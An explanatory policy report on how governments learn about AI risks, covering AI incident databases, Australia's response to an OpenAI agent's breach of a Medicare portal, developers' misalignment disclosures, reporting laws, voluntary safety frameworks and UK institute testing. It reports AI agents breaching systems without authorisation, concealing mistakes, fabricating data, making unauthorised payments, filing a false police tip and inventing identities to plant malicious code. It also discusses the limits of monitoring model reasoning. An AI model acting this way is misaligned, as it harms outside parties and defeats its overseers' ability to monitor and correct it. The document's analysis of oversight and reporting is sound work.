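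The notices gave the EPA much more control, however. It used them to limit the use of some materials, require gloves and respirators for workers, and order tests where it needed them. Under the voluntary programme it could only ask for tests, and four companies agreed to take part. This fits Carpenter's finding that drug companies supply evidence more readily while they are waiting for approval. The comparison is imperfect because new chemicals may differ from nanoscale forms of old ones. The compulsory system also missed some companies that owed notices, which the EPA found only through the voluntary programme.

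In all three cases, when companies had a choice, they withheld much of what they knew or did not investigate. The cases are not a random sample, and all come mainly from one unusually litigious country, where the risk of lawsuits may make companies more cautious about admitting faults. An industry with fewer secrets or more trust in its regulator might volunteer more information. Airlines already share safety data voluntarily under legal protections that spaceflight companies lack, and Ligor and colleagues recommended that the FAA and the spaceflight industry look for a way to collect such data without making it public.

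None of the cases shows what early substantive rules would have done. Supporters of restraint can point out that no passenger had died on a US commercial spaceflight by November 2026, and that rules from 2012 might have suited vehicles that nobody flies any more. They can also call the car case a partial success, because officials drafting a driving test in 2017 might not have thought of school buses and fire engines, which they now know cause trouble. But NHTSA learned about such problems from vehicles on public roads, where other people bore part of the risk. Even if it meets its own deadline, it will have taken more than a decade from its first guidance to finish the rules.

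Automated cars may also be unusually easy for regulators to learn about. A crash leaves damage, and often witnesses and a police report, so NHTSA could define in a couple of sentences what companies had to report. Nanoparticles that slowly harm people leave no such trace, and neither do hiring tools that reject the wrong applicants.

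## What AI incident reporting has revealed

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, can do something nobody wanted on someone else's website without leaving damage the owner would notice. The only record may be in the developer's logs. Governments learn of AI incidents, events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, when journalists write about them, companies disclose them voluntarily, or a law requires someone to report them.

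### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a non-profit, has indexed more than 1,300 incidents. Readers submit press reports, and editors decide whether each one describes a new incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automates much of this work. Software collects news stories, and an AI model sorts them into incidents, where harm has happened, and hazards, where it might happen.

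One entry, the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), is classed as an incident because a press article reported that the model had deleted users' files and whole databases without their consent. The explanation for the label is AI-generated and relies on that article. An earlier entry, the OECD's *OpenAI Uncovers and Controls Harmful 'Personas' in AI Models* (2025), covers a laboratory finding about how flawed training data can produce harmful behaviour, along with OpenAI's methods for correcting it. Counting entries without sorting them would therefore combine safety research with reports of actual harm.

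An incident enters either database only after a victim or researcher notices the problem and a journalist thinks it worth a story. This skews the records towards harms that are visible and new, and towards companies that readers have heard of.

Coverage of AI incidents is probably much better where people check AI output for a living. In court cases, opposing lawyers look up each other's citations, and judges write down what they find, while nobody does this for rejected job applicants. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court cases involving citations that AI invented, and it grew by 35 cases in one week of 2026.

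Neither general database can work out its own reporting rate, because that would require counting the incidents nobody wrote about. Statisticians have a partial solution, which they also use to estimate animal populations. If two independent lists contain n₁ and n₂ incidents, and m incidents appear on both, the total number N is roughly

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

Suppose journalists recorded 40 incidents in a year, companies recorded 30, and 10 were on both lists. Journalists would have found a third of the companies' incidents, and if they found the same share of all incidents, the total would be 120. This method works only if the two lists are compiled independently. Journalists often learn of an incident from the company's own announcement, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. A government would need a second list not compiled from the news, which compulsory reports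 could provide.

### What Australia chose in 2025

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, on matters such as testing, human oversight and record-keeping. It decided not to proceed with them, and its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing law and voluntary guidance instead of a comprehensive AI Act (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

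The Australian Government gave learning as one of its reasons for waiting to regulate. In *Keep Australians safe*, the part of its plan that deals with risk, ministers said they would respond to challenges as they arose and "as our understanding of the strengths and limitations of AI evolves", and would support safety research "to inform when and how to respond". The waiting was deliberate, but it had no fixed end and no test for ending it. The government promised only that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary.

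The plan gave the government some ways to learn. A new AI Safety Institute would monitor and test AI systems and share what it found about their risks and harms. Existing regulators would look for harms in their own fields and tell the institute about gaps in the law. But the plan did not require companies to report incidents. If something went wrong inside a developer's own systems, the institute would have to rely on the developer to disclose it voluntarily.

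By late May 2026 the government had warned its own agencies, in *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, that frontier AI made known vulnerabilities and old computer systems riskier, creating a "vulnerability storm". But it had not found out whether developers' own agents were already reaching government systems, or whether a developer would say so promptly if they were.

The policy of restraint then ended for other reasons. In July Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that the government would legislate national AI standards, with a bill due in early 2027. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, called this a significant policy pivot. The standards would require data centres to meet new energy rules and AI companies to pay Australian creators. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) attributes the change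 to fears about national security and the speed of the technology. When Albanese made the announcement, ministers did not know that one of OpenAI's agents had already breached a government health portal.

### Ninety-two days

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and retrieved public and non-public data. The prime minister's office learned of this 92 days later.

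| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | June 19 to August 12 | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency | August 12 to September 10 | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | September 10 to September 19 | 9 |

OpenAI's security team found the breach while reviewing "billions" of past training and evaluation runs. The team had documented the case by August 12 at the latest, and may have known about it a little earlier. The agent had reached at least four Australian government websites in all, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026).

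OpenAI then emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, uses to receive cybersecurity tips from the public. The email described a security vulnerability and offered a briefing. Staff saw it about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and did not confirm the vulnerability until September 15. The AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up partly to share information about AI harms, heard no earlier than the prime minister's office did.

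A reporting law would have shortened only part of this delay. A requirement to report within 72 hours of discovery would have made OpenAI write by August 15, 26 days earlier than it did. A 15-day limit would have shortened the delay by 14 days. The 54 days before OpenAI noticed anything depended on how well it monitored its own agents, and the last nine depended on how officials in Canberra handled an unusual email.

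OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Albanese called the direct effects minor. Services Australia might have noticed a more damaging breach sooner, but it began investigating this one only after OpenAI wrote to it.

### What the government decided afterwards

The government commissioned a rapid review in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on November 10. Ministers initially held back the full report, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's own department (PM&C). It calls both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, and also criticizes the government. Officials had well-tested procedures for malicious hacking, but these were "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Because nobody was sure how novel the breach was, the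 wider policy questions went unexamined at first.

The review's main recommendation on evidence is that the government "consider" mandatory AI safety reporting with time limits. This would cover cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that the developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. The review also recommends exploring protections for developers and others who disclose incidents or near misses. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that these protections would resemble Australia's existing "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what agencies may do with information that companies give them about cyber attacks. The review also suggests secondments to AI companies, and encouraging those companies to train models in Australia to give the government more leverage over them.

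Albanese said that companies would have to report AI breaches and that a new AI safety regulator would be able to impose significant penalties, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Companies would also have to maintain security controls, identify and manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models, publish safety frameworks and keep up with changing standards. The AI Safety Institute would evaluate the models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). These measures depend on the bill planned for 2027.

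In October, a parliamentary committee had advised the government to take the more intrusive step of placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents themselves, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). This would address a weakness of ordinary reporting duties, which let the company decide what it has found.

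The breach also changed how the government treated a known danger. The May advice had warned agencies about old computer systems. At the end of September the government ordered departments to review theirs urgently, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). One minor incident with a named victim seems to have influenced officials more than an accurate general warning had.

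Australia therefore learned from experience, and the lesson informed a decision within two months of OpenAI's email. But the government learned this only because a foreign company conducted a retrospective search and chose to disclose what it found. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring such notices, and acknowledged that the decision to notify was currently theirs. The government could have found out in December 2025 that notification was voluntary by asking what would oblige a developer to do it.

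### What companies volunteered in 2026

OpenAI's notice to Australia was one of a series of disclosures. The company created a public page for them after its agents broke into systems in July at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It had seen warning signs weeks before that breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's own investigation found that training may have accidentally rewarded some of the behaviour involved.

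On September 4 outside researchers published a report on roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Its email to Services Australia followed within the week, though the published timeline does not show that these events prompted it.

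The first six reports under the framework appeared on September 16. They described attempts by models to conceal mistakes, fabricate data and act without permission, all during training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally.

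By mid-October the page listed 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) found that most had occurred in May or June and that OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, which OpenAI rated critical, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, on June 26, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

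The evidence was available much earlier. Both models had written out their reasoning as they worked, and in both cases that reasoning raised the question of whether the action was ethical or permitted. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have read it at the time. In the hospital case, a second AI model graded the first one's answers but did not consistently mark the behaviour as a problem. Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's tests of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, found a substantial decline in how much the model's reasoning could reveal about misbehaviour.

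Anthropic similarly reported, between July 30 and September 9, four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. On October 9 it disclosed that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including those of US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site's operators had this evidence from the start, but they marked the tip as spam and had no way of knowing that a misbehaving AI had produced it. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the case, a delay the police called unacceptable.

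These disclosures showed outsiders that the incidents mostly came from models that developers were still training or testing. Much of the debate about AI rules had concerned products that people use, such as the hiring tool in the UK government's example. In response to the incidents, OpenAI blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring to all such runs, and Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Microsoft had published far less about Bing Chat in 2023 than these companies did about their incidents.

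Even so, the 19 cases are a poor basis for estimating how common such behaviour is. OpenAI chose which events to publish and how much detail to give, and it did not name the government website with the hospital data. There were billions of runs, but nobody outside the company knows in how many of them its searches would have flagged a problem. It is also unclear why the cases are concentrated in May and June. OpenAI's agents may have behaved worse in those months, or its staff may have searched those months more thoroughly.

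It is also unclear whether a company under less pressure would be as open. OpenAI set up its disclosure page after a breach at another company and promised its framework the day after outsiders exposed the wiki posts. A developer whose incidents nobody else had noticed would have less reason to do either.

### The legal duties

Ordinary breach laws don't cover these cases well. Australia already requires firms to disclose some intrusions within 72 hours, but The Straits Times' report implies that the duty falls on the organisation that suffered the breach. An agency that doesn't know an AI agent has visited its website can't report the visit. The newer AI laws put the duty on the developer.

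| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that provide the systems | Usually 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for the gravest disruptions | In effect December 2027, when the main high-risk rules apply |
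| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Companies that provide the models | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |

The definitions matter more than the deadlines. SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incidents". The first two are loss of control over a model and theft of or tampering with a model, when either causes death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape control or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

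The Medicare breach injured nobody and cost far less than a billion dollars. Some of OpenAI's other cases involved concealment, so they might fall under the last definition, but the developer is the first to judge whether catastrophic risk has materially increased. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that US transparency laws so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". The EU's wider definition includes serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. A minor intrusion into a statistics portal would probably still not meet it.

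Supporters of waiting can cite this as evidence. California's legislators wrote their definitions in 2025, and within a year the most instructive incidents were ones the definitions seem to miss. An Australian reporting law from the same period might have had the same fault, and the government's 2024 guardrails, designed largely around high-risk uses, might not have covered an unreleased research model in a foreign laboratory. Ministers drafting a bill for 2027 know to include misaligned behaviour during training.

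Even legislators who had to guess at definitions could have collected better evidence than a government that did not require incident reports. They could have defined incidents broadly at first and let an agency remove categories that proved useless, as the US car safety regulator did when it stopped asking for some reports of minor crashes. California instead used a narrow list of incidents, so the state was unlikely to receive reports that would show what the list had left out.

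It is too early to judge the reporting duties by what companies have filed. SB 53 exempts individual reports from public records requests, and the state does not have to publish even an anonymous summary until 2027. New York's duty has not started. The EU's duty on the most powerful models has applied for longer, but companies report to regulators, and the act does not require a public register of those reports. Governments may be learning things that outsiders can't see, or they may have received almost nothing. A public count of reports, even without company names, would show which is true.

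### Silence and floods

Critics expect compulsory reporting to fail, either because companies will report too little to avoid lawsuits and fines, or because they will report everything to be safe and overwhelm the regulator with trivial incidents.

A legal duty doesn't guarantee prompt reports. Australian government agencies must report serious data breaches, but were taking three months to do so, according to Information Age's *Govt agencies taking three months to report data breaches* (2026). OpenAI, which had no such duty, wrote to Services Australia 83 days after its agent's breach and 29 days after recording it.

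Reporting deadlines that run from discovery can discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI found many of its cases by searching old records, which it could have left alone. Under a law with heavy penalties for late reports and no duty to monitor, a company that searched carefully would risk fines it could avoid by not searching. Legislators could reduce this incentive by also requiring companies to monitor their agents and keep the records for a fixed period.

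Australia's plans could both encourage and discourage incident reporting. The review recommends exploring protection for those who disclose incidents, but it also asks officials to consider a new "failure to prevent" crime for companies that did not take reasonable steps to stop harmful conduct by a model. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, supported criminal liability, arguing that it is almost impossible to fine such wealthy companies enough. He may be right about deterrence, but the threat of a criminal trial would give companies even more reason to keep dangers out of writing, as Casper and colleagues feared lawsuits would. The government could limit this effect by barring prosecutors from using an incident report against a company that filed it promptly, while still letting them use other evidence.

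A reporting duty could also produce too many reports, depending on how the law defines an incident. AI agents often ignore small instructions, so a developer that runs billions of tests could generate an enormous number of reports if the law covered every unauthorised act. A narrower duty could require individual reports only for actions that affected somebody outside the company, and summary figures for the rest. OpenAI's 19 published cases would not have overwhelmed any regulator, although a compulsory threshold might well have produced more.

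Services Australia took a day and a half to notice a single email, so volume is only part of the difficulty. The Australian Computer Society, whose members would do much of the model testing and incident investigation, asked the government to set clear requirements for the people it will rely on. Its chief executive asked where those people were in the plan.

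## What companies' voluntary safety frameworks have revealed

No law clearly required OpenAI to publish the incidents it disclosed in 2026. Since 2023, governments that preferred not to legislate had relied on companies' promises to share this kind of information.

### Three sets of promises

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find dangers. They would share information about risks with governments and each other, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. They would also reward outsiders who reported flaws and protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. The other three commitments covered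 labelling AI-generated media, research on harms to society, and using AI on problems such as climate change. The companies meant to follow all eight until regulation covered the same issues, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

If the companies kept their promises to share what testers found, officials would learn even of dangers that were not made public. Around the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the UK government obtained seven safety policies and a pledge of priority access to models. The pledge offered more evidence than the policies because it would let officials test the models themselves.

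At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Each framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" as a last resort, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In principle, a government could then ask whether a model had reached a threshold and whether the company had applied the safeguards it promised.

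Eight of the 20 companies had not published a safety framework by late 2025. At least 12 companies had published or announced one by then, more than half of them during 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues checked how far the 16 signatories had kept their eight commitments to the White House. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in what each company had published up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

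The average company satisfied 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

Companies did best where openness cost them little. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. The average for labelling AI-generated media was 92 percent, partly because companies whose models made no images or audio got full marks automatically. But only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average there was about 17 percent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent, which must be an error,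 because only five companies scored above zero and none scored above 66.7.)

Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. A company may also have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. A high score doesn't prove that the promise changed anything, because a company could earn points for things it would have done anyway. The White House had not set up a way to monitor the commitments, so university researchers had to work out what they could from the companies' own documents.

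### Whether companies became more open

Stanford researchers have scored major AI developers since 2023 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Each edition has 100 indicators, such as whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Original set |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Same as 2023 |
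| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | Revised, some of them harder |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the original indicators, so the 21-point rise is probably mostly real, although the researchers added companies. The later fall is harder to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes it as a deterioration, but according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers had made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time. A company that was as open as before could have received a lower score.

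The 2025 edition is more informative about what companies leave out. Companies tended to disclose the results of tests for capabilities and risks, but said much less about their methods or the involvement of outsiders. A regulator who receives a test result without the method can't judge how far to trust it. The members of the Frontier Model Forum ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to aim for a high one.

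The newest assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades for safety frameworks alone ranged from B- to F, according to the institute's summary. These grades depend heavily on the reviewers' judgment, and one reviewer leads a group that advocates AI regulation.

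The index also describes changes that are easier to verify. As legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks. Google DeepMind, for example, added manipulation, misalignment and the risks of using models internally. But all of these companies except xAI had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger limit. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. The voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

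### How Anthropic rewrote its framework

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. It consisted of if-then commitments, such as adding stronger safeguards against misuse and theft if a model became able to help people make biological weapons. The company replaced much of this policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund compare the two versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the text in force from July.

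| Subject | Before February 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that Anthropic cannot make acceptable | Implied promise to pause development and release | Promise to delay only if Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Anthropic's own commitment at higher capability levels | Recommendation to the whole industry |
| Written case that the risks of automated AI research are acceptable | Required once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | Recommendation to the industry, at a higher threshold |
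| Overall risk assessment | No regular report | Public report every three to six months, including some unreleased models |
| Future safety goals | No public list | Published roadmap, not binding |

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It weakened its promises about later and more dangerous models, and strengthened its promises to explain itself.

Anthropic's experience is some of the most useful evidence that any voluntary framework has produced. Anthropic (2026) had expected to be able to tell when a model crossed a threshold, but when its models came close, the tests could not show whether they had crossed it. The models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful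 models were available by the time such studies finished.

Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade governments to act. It found that its own uncertainty weakened its public case, and that US policy had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic has the most detailed framework of any developer, but it spent more than two years looking for a clear signal of biological risk and did not find one. This is a problem for any government that is waiting for clear evidence from developers.

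Williams and Freund point out that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. Casper and colleagues feared that the same incentive would discourage candour across a whole industry.

Williams and Freund first disliked the new version of Anthropic's safety framework but came to prefer it on balance. They think an honest, weaker promise is better than one the company would not have kept. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They also argue that if Anthropic can't act safely alone because its competitors won't, it should press harder for regulation.

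### Whether anyone could detect a broken promise

Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but checking whether the company has followed it is much harder because the company runs the tests and decides what the results mean. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 frameworks on 65 criteria and gave them low scores. Much of the wording was so vague that readers could not predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its commitments.

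The first version of Anthropic's policy included a promise to pause, but a footnote let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version widened the exception to cover cases where a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could therefore have lowered its safeguards and still followed its policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people thought the promise was binding and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

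By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, had both promised to let outsiders review whether they comply with their safety frameworks, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). Anthropic's review takes place about once a year and covers whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were safe.

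Anthropic must commission a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. Anthropic's leaders, or the trust that helps oversee the company, decide whether too much is missing. The trust can also request a review at any time, and at least 200 employees see the unredacted report, so some people outside the leadership could object. An outsider checking compliance would also have to track changes to the policy itself, which Anthropic revised four more times between April and July 2026.

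### What the UK institute learned

The UK's AI Security Institute provides the best evidence that voluntary access can work. It began testing in November 2023 and had evaluated more than 30 frontier systems two years later. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, summarised the results:

- Models completed half of the apprentice-level hacking tasks on average, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024.
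- In tests of skills that a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, success rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025.
- Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory, compared with people who had only the internet.
- Testers found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system, but one model took experts 40 times as much effort to break as another released six months earlier.

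Besides revealing a risk, the last result shows that developers can make misuse much harder. But the report combined its results instead of comparing named developers, so readers could not tell whose safeguards were weak.

The institute has since published more about individual models. In April 2026 it found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It also tests models after release, including open models, which anyone can download. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that two recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Governments need to know this gap because it indicates how long they have to prepare after a dangerous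 ability appears in a closed model.

In July 2026 the institute discovered that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions during its own tests. It had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents took 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In the worst case, an agent tried and failed to put malicious code into a real open-source project, inventing online identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. These conditions differed from ordinary use, so the rate is weak evidence about commercial products. But the institute learned about the behaviour directly and disclosed it without having to wait for a developer to do so.

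### Access that others could withdraw

The institute has no legal right to see any model. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, as Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*. Parliament then had trouble checking whether access had improved. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from January 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to say which models the government had received, citing commercial and security sensitivities.

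The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in February Narayan told MPs and peers that the institute's access was unparalleled and that he saw no reason to change its legal basis. By July he no longer ruled out legislation. On September 1 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Financial Times called this a first for a major model, a claim that is hard to reconcile with what MPs had found in 2024. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US officials had reviewed them.

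The institute regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Narayan, who had lobbied for this, warned that Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. A British law could overcome a company's reluctance to cooperate, but it might not help much if the US government ordered the company to refuse.

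Voluntary access also gives the institute an uneven view of the industry. In July Narayan said that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had given it their recent models before release. The same three companies ranked highest in the Future of Life Institute's index. If xAI or DeepSeek doesn't offer the same access, officials learn least about the companies whose safety practices the index's reviewers considered worst.

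### Whether the findings changed anything

In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government says that the institute's findings have led to "tangible changes to AI models before deployment". Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. Supporters of waiting can reasonably count this as a success, since fixing a flaw before release may prevent more harm than a rule that arrives two years later.

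Binding rules that came from the tests are harder to find. In his February evidence, Narayan gave the example of chatbots that the Online Safety Act did not cover, a gap the government had sought powers to close. He said the gap was found mainly through conversations in Parliament. He credited the institute with helping officials understand child safety, so its work may have contributed, but he did not link any rule to a test result. He had also not seen a single review of the gaps in AI law, which MPs had first requested in 2023.

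One obstacle may be that legislators see only part of the evidence. Until December 2025 the AI Security Institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In July 2026 a committee of the UK Parliament asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. The committee waited almost two months for a response and was then offered a date during a recess.

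### Frameworks as drafts for law

Governments may have learned more from companies' voluntary frameworks by having something to copy. Anthropic says its policy helped shape California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing the EU code is voluntary, but it gives companies an official way to show that they comply with binding duties in the AI Act.

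| Subject | Voluntary frameworks | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Company chooses them | Large developers must publish and explain their own | Company must define measurable risk levels |
| Unacceptable risk | Several companies have weakened pledges to pause | No duty to pause | Company must not proceed until the risk is acceptable |
| Reports to government | Optional | Regular summaries of risks from internal use | Report on each model by the time of its release |
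| Outside evaluation | Company decides | Company must explain how it uses outside evaluators | Required, with exceptions |

The resemblance is strong enough to support Anthropic's claim. Legislators adopted the idea of a written framework with thresholds and matching safeguards, which companies had already shown they could produce. SB 53 also partly fixes the main weakness of voluntary frameworks by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and barring them from making misleading statements about their compliance. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

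But California lets companies decide what to promise. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause promise. Companies that follow the EU code are expected to hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable, which is more than several companies now promise voluntarily. However, each company proposes its own test of what is acceptable.

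The history of thresholds offers some support to both sides of the debate over waiting. The EU published its code in July 2025, seven months before Anthropic reported that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Had the drafters waited, they might have relied less on measurable risk levels. But Anthropic learned this by trying to apply thresholds to real models, and companies would have learned the same thing under a law that required them to try. The experts behind the Future of Life Institute's index still want measurable thresholds, so there is no agreement that rules should rely on them less.

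California, New York and the EU made the frameworks a legal requirement, with little evidence that they reduce harm. The UK had promised to learn from voluntary action but did not make them a requirement. Wang and colleagues looked for signs that companies had kept their promises, and Stelling and colleagues judged the quality of the documents. Neither group measured whether companies with good frameworks have fewer dangerous incidents.

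That comparison may become harder for outsiders to make. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information to private channels. Under SB 53, for example, companies regularly send summaries of internal risks to a state emergency office, and the public does not automatically see them.

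## What testing toolkits, supervised trials and advisory guidelines have revealed

Safety frameworks and the UK institute's model tests concern the few companies that build frontier AI. Most organisations that use AI, such as banks, hospitals and employers, put someone else's model into their own products or services. A government that holds off regulating them needs other ways to find out what goes wrong. Singapore gives companies software for testing their AI. The US state of Utah relaxes rules for companies that agree to share information. The UK has asked its existing regulators to apply general principles and promised to monitor the results.

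### Singapore's toolkit and pilot

Singapore launched AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework with its own software, in 2022. To test a hiring tool, a company loads the tool's model into the software, along with a set of past applications and the correct decision for each. The software measures whether the tool makes more mistakes about one group than another, whether small changes to an application change its answer, and which details influence it most. Software can't test principles such as accountability or human oversight, so the company's staff work through a checklist for those and cite documents as evidence. The company then receives a report.

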